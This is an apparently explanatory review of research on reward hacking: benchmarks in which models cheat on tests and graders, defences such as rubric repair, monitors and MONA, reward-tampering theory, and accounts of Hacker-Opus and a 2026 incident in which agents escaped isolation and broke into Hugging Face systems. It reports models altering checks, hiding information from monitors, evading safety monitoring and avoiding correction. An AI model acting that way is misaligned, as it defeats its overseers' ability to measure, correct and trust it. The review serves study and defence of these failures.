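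*TASTE* (August 2026), by Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton at Anthropic, tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. That is about 55 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 4 percent of the time. The experts' choices are also an uncertain target, since the human figure implies that a person would disagree with them on almost a quarter of the pairs. A developer who used such a model to help people judge safety research would have little reason to expect better decisions.

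## Using tests, rubrics and model graders as feedback

Code is easier to judge than a research proposal because a computer can run it. Developers who train coding agents rely heavily on software tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are inexpensive and give the same result every time, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. A sorting function can pass ten tests and still fail on an empty list. A function that only looks up the ten expected answers also passes, although it can't sort any other list.

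Other tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model decide which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the share of criteria met. If the rubric's only criteria are that the answer names a likely cause and a treatment, an answer that recommends the right drug at the wrong dose can get full marks.

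*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how even carefully built tests can fail to check what was intended. The team turns real changes to public software projects into exercises. It restores a project to its state before a change, gives the agent the original request, and scores the agent's work with tests the project's programmers wrote. It keeps an exercise only if the tests fail on the old version and pass on the new one. This shows that the tests distinguish the two versions, but not that they match the request. Some requests are only a few words long or refer to a private discussion that the agent can't see. Some tests check a function that the request never mentioned, or require output that includes the original programmer's typo.

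Correct work can therefore fail the tests and wrong work can pass them, and both mistakes mislead training.

### Cheating in leading models

The problem became plain in leading models in June 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up instead of solving the tasks. The models showed that they knew users would not want this, and when METR asked, they disavowed cheating.

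Telling a model not to cheat made little difference. Rogero reproduces METR's figures for one comparison of instructions:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

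All these rates are multiples of 5 percent, which would fit METR running the task 20 times with each instruction. If so, the gap between 80 and 70 percent is two runs, and the table doesn't establish that any of the instructions helped.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, caution that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks, not estimates of how often leading models cheat. Other tests have also found cheating. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and classified 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents frequently submitted results they had recognised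 as invalid.

### The effect of reasoning training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested their suspicion that reasoning training causes specification gaming. In this training, a model writes out its working and reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching a correct answer. The researchers built eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its users would not want.

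In one setting, the model works in customer service and must end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. It talks to a friendly customer and an angry one, both played by another model, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for the angry customer. In another, the model records a company's sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, and it can reach the quota only by recording an invalid one, such as a colleague's. In a third, the model does data entry, and one task file is empty. The model knows that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. It games the check if it invents an answer without reporting that the file is empty.

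The remaining settings are an email assistant that can hide a message recommending a rival assistant, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and easy and hard programming problems in which one test expects the wrong output. The leading models in the study, all from 2025, each gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often.

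To examine the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model before and after that training: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo 3. The later model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms, so a model that had gamed 10 percent of the time would now do so 13 to 27 percent of the time. OLMo 3 had the smallest increase, perhaps because its earlier version had already learned to imitate written reasoning.

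The increase was much larger in coding. It averaged 301 percent in the three settings the researchers count as coding, which include data entry, and 43 percent in the five others. The models may have learned these exploits during reasoning training, much of which uses programming problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect larger increases elsewhere if developers extend such training to more kinds of work. Some of the rise may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to use exploits, because some of the earlier models struggled with data entry and never got far enough to game it.

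How developers trained a model affected gaming more than how long it reasoned in use. All six models tested at different settings gamed more with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

Instructions worked better here than in METR's comparison, probably because they named the exact exploit. Forbidding invalid sales brought the rate in the sales setting close to zero. Telling models to skip any task they could not do cut invented answers in data entry to below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. The programming settings improved less. Developers can forbid an exploit by name only after discovering it, so such instructions are unlikely to work better than this in practice.

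### Whether more capable models cheat more

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as tracing a fault through log files or speeding up a program. Models could solve each task honestly or take shortcuts of the kind found in ordinary evaluations. For example, a model could read an answer file left beside the data, invent the output of a skipped step, or alter the code that measured its performance.

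Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed the most tasks, at 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated most, in 13.9 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, cheated in 0.6 percent. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. At each of the four companies in the study, the models trained with more emphasis on reasoning through reinforcement learning cheated more. In this benchmark, training choices therefore seem to affect cheating more than capability does, although the models also differed in other ways.

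Rogero summarises several other results from 2026. SpecBench, a test on long coding projects, found less reward hacking in more capable models. The coding-tool company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor also had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of the successful repairs. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often on its software tasks than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

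Task difficulty could explain part of the disagreement. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. The rate for o3 rose to 19.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0 to 1.2 percent, a change too small to be conclusive on its own.

Suppose every model cheats half the time when it gets stuck. A weak model that gets stuck on 40 percent of all tasks will cheat on 20 percent of all tasks, and a stronger model that gets stuck on 10 percent will cheat on 5 percent. A benchmark with fixed tasks would show cheating falling as models improve. But if people give the stronger model harder work, so that it also gets stuck 40 percent of the time, it will cheat as often as the weak one.

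Cheating may also depend on whether a model can check its own work. When Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first one graded against data the model could not see. Studies also calculate their rates differently, as Cursor's 63 percent is a share of successful repairs, while Thaman's rates include failed attempts. A stronger model can also find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, which raises its cheating rate, even as its better honest work lowers it.

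### How a few examples can start it

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task to find out where cheating begins. The model must combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can change both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the check. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. A separate calculation, which training never uses, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

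When the researchers trained eight open models directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then added a common preliminary step, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being prompted to cheat. The check could not remove them because successful cheats pass it.

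After the imitation stage, the models still almost never cheated, but some began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated when trained directly, ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems. The examples had led it to try cheating occasionally, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that behavior. Llama 3.1 8B never began cheating, so the effect also depends on the model. In another test with 2,000 examples, smaller models began cheating sooner when a larger share of the examples were cheats.

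The cheating carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 3 percent of the original Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions were cheats, compared with 38 percent after both stages of training. Another model judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. In the arithmetic task, the trained model had disabled the check, but here it wrote the visible tests' expected answers into its code, so it had apparently learned to look for ways to pass and not just one trick.

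Every remedy tested on Qwen2.5-7B brought cheating in the arithmetic task below 20 percent, but some also badly hurt the model's honest performance. With a strict instruction not to alter the tests, the model solved no problems. With a reward penalty for cheating, it kept improving. Comparing the files before and after would be enough to detect cheating in this task. The best result came from removing the cheats from the examples before the model imitated them. It then hardly ever cheated and solved about 78 percent of the problems. This method requires knowing which solutions are truly correct, but only once, for a fixed set of examples.

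### Agents that copy one another

Cheating can also spread without training when agents read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. As in some earlier benchmarks, each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to report the test or submit code that failed it.

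When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

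When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the word "accepted" may work as permission, and that the code itself shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't. Agents can still see that method after a rejection removes the permission.

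Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem whose record was empty. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid tested networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. The share was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

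Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came before the cheat was accepted. In one set of teams, a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent when the cheat was unlabeled.

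Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found more copying in the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 than in GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

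### What model graders overrate

A model grader can judge qualities that tests can't, but it has biases that training can exploit. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, a grader that looked at the code and still images of the page rewarded longer code, and the models learned to write more and more of it. The team then used a grader that clicks, scrolls and fills in forms before scoring the page. With this grader, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

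Rubrics are supposed to limit such biases by breaking quality into specific criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in medicine and science. They trained models using scores from a cheap grader, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 training steps, they had both this grader and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

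On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger grader's score then fell from its peak of 31 percent, while the weaker grader's climbed to 72 percent. If the weaker grader were only too generous, it would have overrated answers throughout training, and the two scores would not have moved in opposite directions. Late in training, the answers had become largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" whatever the content. On the science questions, every answer late in training reached the maximum length.

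The proposed remedy is to omit a random part of the rubric, typically 30 to 50 percent of the criteria, each time the grader's verdicts are converted into a reward. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns no extra reward in steps that omit that criterion. The table gives the stronger grader's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

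| Criteria left out | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Randomly leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, a developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the best point would score 67.5, ten points above the late average with half the criteria left out. Finding that point takes repeated checks by the stronger grader, which costs 20 times as much, so omission is most useful to developers who can't afford those checks.

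Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both are left out a quarter of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raises that to half the time, and this version did better at every model size. But giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than the plain rubric on the medical questions. The researchers suggest that this concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

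Even equal weights do not give criteria equal influence, because a grader often gives each verdict as a number that reflects its confidence. If meeting criterion A raises the total by 20 points and meeting B or C raises it by 5 each, an answer that meets only A beats one that meets both B and C. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured these gaps for one grader and found an average of 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9. The grader ranked two answers correctly 99 percent of the time when the imbalance favoured the better one and 86 percent of the time when it favoured the worse one.

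Rescaling the verdicts so that every criterion counts the same made the rankings worse, partly because it magnified random errors on criteria where the grader was unsure. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any single criterion can separate two answers, which produced better rankings than the other methods they compared.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before a model learns to exploit them during training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of gap. A rubric can omit a criterion. For example, one that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. A criterion can also be too vague, such as one that requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition contains.

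Their method sets several AI agents to work on each rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The grader scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair agent rewrites the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new rubric catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

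This continues for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics written in a single attempt picked the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the strongest rival method and 77.1 percent for the repaired rubrics. In one test, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the repairs mostly made criteria more precise. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer, the resulting rubrics picked the better answer just 71.7 percent of the time.

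Models trained with the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less gaming, since the researchers did not track a stronger grader's score during training. The method also depends on the judge that confirms defects. If the judge and the grader both miss a problem, the repaired rubric will not cover it either.

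### Hardening a grader

These methods are part of a longer procedure that starts with checking the tasks. The Qwen team had a model explore each coding exercise, run commands and read the tests before deciding whether the exercise was sound. The model was good at recognising unclear instructions but noticeably worse at recognising tests that did not match the instructions. Exercises that an agent never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer should not assume that they are just difficult. Removing the faulty exercises before training improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

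Next, the developer puts the grader and any hints out of the agent's reach. Thaman tested simple measures: protecting the files used for scoring, rejecting badly formed output, checking each step, varying intermediate results and restricting which files the agent can read. Together they cut cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of cases, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Stricter protection of the scoring process had the largest effect of any single measure, reducing cheating by 41.5 percent. The Qwen team also deletes any project history that could reveal the later fix, and turns off internet access where a task doesn't need it.

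At this stage the developer can attack the grader, as in rubric repair, and remove cheats from any examples the model will imitate. Some exploits will appear only during training. In the Qwen team's hardened exercises, agents passed the tests in 60 percent of all runs and in 72 percent of the runs in which they had retrieved an existing solution, so training would still reward retrieval. They passed in only 41 percent of the runs in which they had tampered with the scoring program, but tampering may still have helped, because agents may turn to it mainly when they are stuck.

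The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each run, including commands, file changes and internet access, and lowers the reward when it finds a pattern on its list of suspicious patterns. Another model regularly inspects recent runs for new tricks and adds them to the list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
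| Passed the tests, with a suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. However, the same monitor shaped the training and decided which passes were clean, so a new trick that it missed would count as a clean pass. Checking for such tricks would require a separate measure that played no part in training.

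### Verification as the bottleneck

The Qwen team argues that coding agents can now write complicated software faster than anyone can reliably check it, whereas checking a solution has traditionally been easier than producing one. A training signal needs to be cheap, reflect what people want and resist exploitation, but most existing methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they capture little of what people want. Model graders are cheap and capture more of it, but a strong enough model learns to exploit them. Human experts do well at recognizing what people want and resisting exploitation, but they cost too much to judge every run.

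The team has also tried learning from users, who know what they wanted. It analysed more than 125,000 conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20 percent of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction and only 3.5 percent expressed approval, because satisfied users usually move on to the next request. Training on these reactions raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. But engineers, like other human judges, can react only to faults they notice.

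The team concludes from this that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their graders. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, likewise finds that the difficulty of checking what agents did is often a greater obstacle than the limits of their ability. The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, which implies that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as required. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem does not prevent anyone from checking a particular program or requiring an agent to supply a proof along with its code.

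The practical evidence is stronger. The Qwen team had to add to its monitor regularly during training, and models cheated more on Thaman's harder tasks even though the shortcuts had not changed. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluations improve along with the models.

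## When the system can act on its own evaluation

Some of the Qwen team's coding agents tampered with the program that scored their work. A better test would catch bad code that passes a weak one, but an agent that can rewrite the scoring program can give itself any score, however good the tests are.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed when a system has an incentive to interfere with its own evaluation. They considered the whole process that links an agent's behaviour to its reward: the code that computes the reward, the sensors that supply the code with information, and the feedback people use to update the code. An agent could change the code or the feedback, or corrupt the information the code receives. A self-driving car would corrupt the information if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear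 to have arrived.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if an unbroken chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. When an agent can reach its own reward code, the diagram contains both of these chains:

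action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

People want the agent to earn its reward by changing the state of the world. If the agent can also change the reward function, the reward can rise without any benefit to them. If a policy tries such tampering during training and this raises the reward, training will reinforce the tampering.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For instance, the agent would gain nothing by changing a reward function that already gave every outcome the maximum reward.

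Their running example is a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there. At each step the agent receives

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

D and K are settings that can each be +1 or −1, and the agent flips a setting by standing on a particular square. The settings start out wrong, with D at −1 and K at +1, but they become correct when the agent passes the user.

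Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond. An agent that passes the user and brings in the diamond earns 1 point a step. An agent that avoids the user, flips D to +1 and brings in all three objects earns 3 points a step, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours tampering.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should judge its plans by the reward function it has now. The agent still predicts what will happen, but it scores the predicted outcome with its current settings, even if the plan would change them. Flipping D and bringing in everything then scores 2 − 1 = 1, while bringing in only the rocks scores 2, so the agent no longer gains by flipping D.

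An agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function has no incentive to tamper with that function, but it can also resist when people need to correct it. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting rocks may foresee that a correction would make it stop. It counts that as a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids the user. The remedy is to have the agent plan as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. The prospect of a correction then doesn't affect its plans, so it neither avoids the user nor changes the reward function.

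| How the agent plans | What it does in the gridworld |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Makes both objects pay, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores future changes | Passes the user, then collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

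An agent that foresees changes to its reward function will protect the function from accidents, while an agent that ignores such changes will let people modify it. Everitt and colleagues let the designer choose between these two kinds of agent.

The last row describes an agent in an assistance game. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, the agent can gain from influencing the user's feedback only by making it more informative. That is usually welcome, but they point out that it could include forcefully interrogating the user. The agent may also ignore a valid correction if its model of how people give feedback is wrong, which is close to Carey's objection to assistance games.

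These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

### Corrupted information

In another version of the gridworld, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's camera view. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to the lens. Judging plans by the current reward function does not help here, because the function itself never changes.

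The agent has a stronger incentive to cover the lens when the reward function has its own camera, because covering a camera that the agent also uses to navigate would blind the agent.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, as represented in the model it uses to make predictions. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still predict correctly that there is no diamond in the goal area, so it gets no reward for the picture. But someone has to write a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly. If the function misinterprets some states, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering them. Everitt and colleagues argue only that the beliefs are interpretable in principle.

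Engineers could also isolate or encrypt the reward process. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Their own methods protect whatever reward the designer wrote, so they do not help when that reward is flawed. Protecting the score counter would not have changed how the CoastRunners boat behaved, because the boat never tampered with it.

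### Approval for an action not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) addresses corrupted human feedback. The agent learns from approval, a judgement of how good an action is, and normally asks for approval of the action it has just taken. If that action also corrupts the approval, training will reinforce it. A decoupled agent instead asks for approval of a separate action drawn from its policy.

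Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between working, which deserves an approval of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but makes the feedback channel return 10 for whichever action the agent asks about. If the agent asks about the action it took, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. If it asks about a separately drawn action, the channel returns 10 half the time, whichever action was drawn. Working then averages 5.5 and tampering 5, so training favours working.

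The false 10s cancel out because they inflate both actions equally. They would not cancel if the corrupted channel gave 10 for tampering and 0 for working, because tampering would then average 5 and working 0.5.

### Short horizons and foresight

Both kinds of approval agent learn only from immediate approval. MONA, the method from Google DeepMind that rewards each step by an overseer's judgement at the time, also uses a short horizon, and applies it to plans with several steps. It changes what each action is worth in training:

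ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness

The overseer does not have to recognise a trick that pays off later, because a pointless-looking step earns no approval.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in three settings, giving ordinary training and MONA the same feedback in each. In one setting, the model wrote software tests and then code to pass them, and the reward for the tests ignored how much they covered. After ordinary training, Gemini 1.5 Flash earned a high reward, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

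In the loan task, the same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without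 the forbidden information.

The researchers also accidentally ran a version in which the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before training. The penalty therefore does not explain the hiding in this experiment. In general, though, penalising a model's visible reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

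In the last setting, a gridworld agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with the second box and then push both in. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 30, the totals are 0.9 and 1.7. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent pushed in a single box. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the overseer's foresight, they could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

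### What a short horizon costs

MONA almost always gets less measured reward than ordinary training, and some of that loss may reflect worse performance on the intended task. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. The loss matters most in games like Go, where the score measures exactly what people want, and less where the score is unreliable.

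Trying to improve the overseer's foresight by showing it what an action leads to can bring back the unwanted behaviour. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text, and the hidden signals returned because the copy responded to them too. Approval has to rest on whether a plan looks sensible, so an overseer with poor judgement will train a poor agent.

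MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that just returned the expected outputs, and a model can flatter a user in one answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for someone to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues admitted that this could be a severe constraint for very capable systems. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

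### What a system learns from rewarded gaming

MONA and the other designs remove an incentive from training, but they don't guarantee what goals the system will have or how it will behave afterwards. A system that has already earned reward by cheating may also cheat in situations where nobody trained it to.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gave an early demonstration of a model tampering with its own reward. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from echoing a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code. It changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 percent, and hid the change in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change the code in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter users reduced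 the tampering substantially but did not end it. The set-up was artificial because the researchers told the model that it was in training and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment that Rogero describes. A model that had learned to cheat was then trained on human feedback, but it still misbehaved on complex tasks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe this as a case where bad conduct persists after safety training but appears only in certain contexts.

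In 2026, Anthropic trained a large model, which it called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of its own production training environments that it knew were hackable. It wanted to approximate a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in those environments and then misbehaved well beyond them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

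Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, where a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Hacker-Opus behaved normally when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would earn no reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task.

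That makes its goals narrower than those of a system that seeks power. This is limited comfort, because the model would still do serious harm to get a passing score. The narrower goals also make the problem harder to notice. One of the researchers said ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

By then OpenAI had seen similar behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026 it was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolation, began working together, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model drove most of the activity.

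Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they warn that those agents made errors.

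The agents were trying to pass the evaluation. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of all ExploitGym tasks have none. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the required answer without solving the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. Much of their later work was therefore aimed at learning how the scorer operated so that they could trick or tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face, ahead of stealing answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort gained the agents nothing.

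The causal analysis of tampering misses this case. A causal influence diagram shows the ways a system can actually gain reward, and a diagram of this evaluation would have shown no gain from faking evidence of honest work. The agents acted on a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked. Removing a real incentive to tamper does not help if a system still believes the incentive exists.

### How far training explains the incident

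OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environments to cheat, and that training reinforced this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software package but copied the original instead and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, adds that agents learned to look for such workarounds when the tools they needed were missing or did not work.

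OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and they had no access to the internal model to test it. The most direct experimental support comes from Hacker-Opus, which joined in misconduct in a simulation based on the incident, while the model it started from did not. But Hacker-Opus came from another company, and its training concentrated on environments the researchers knew were hackable. Anthropic tentatively called reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for the recent incidents.

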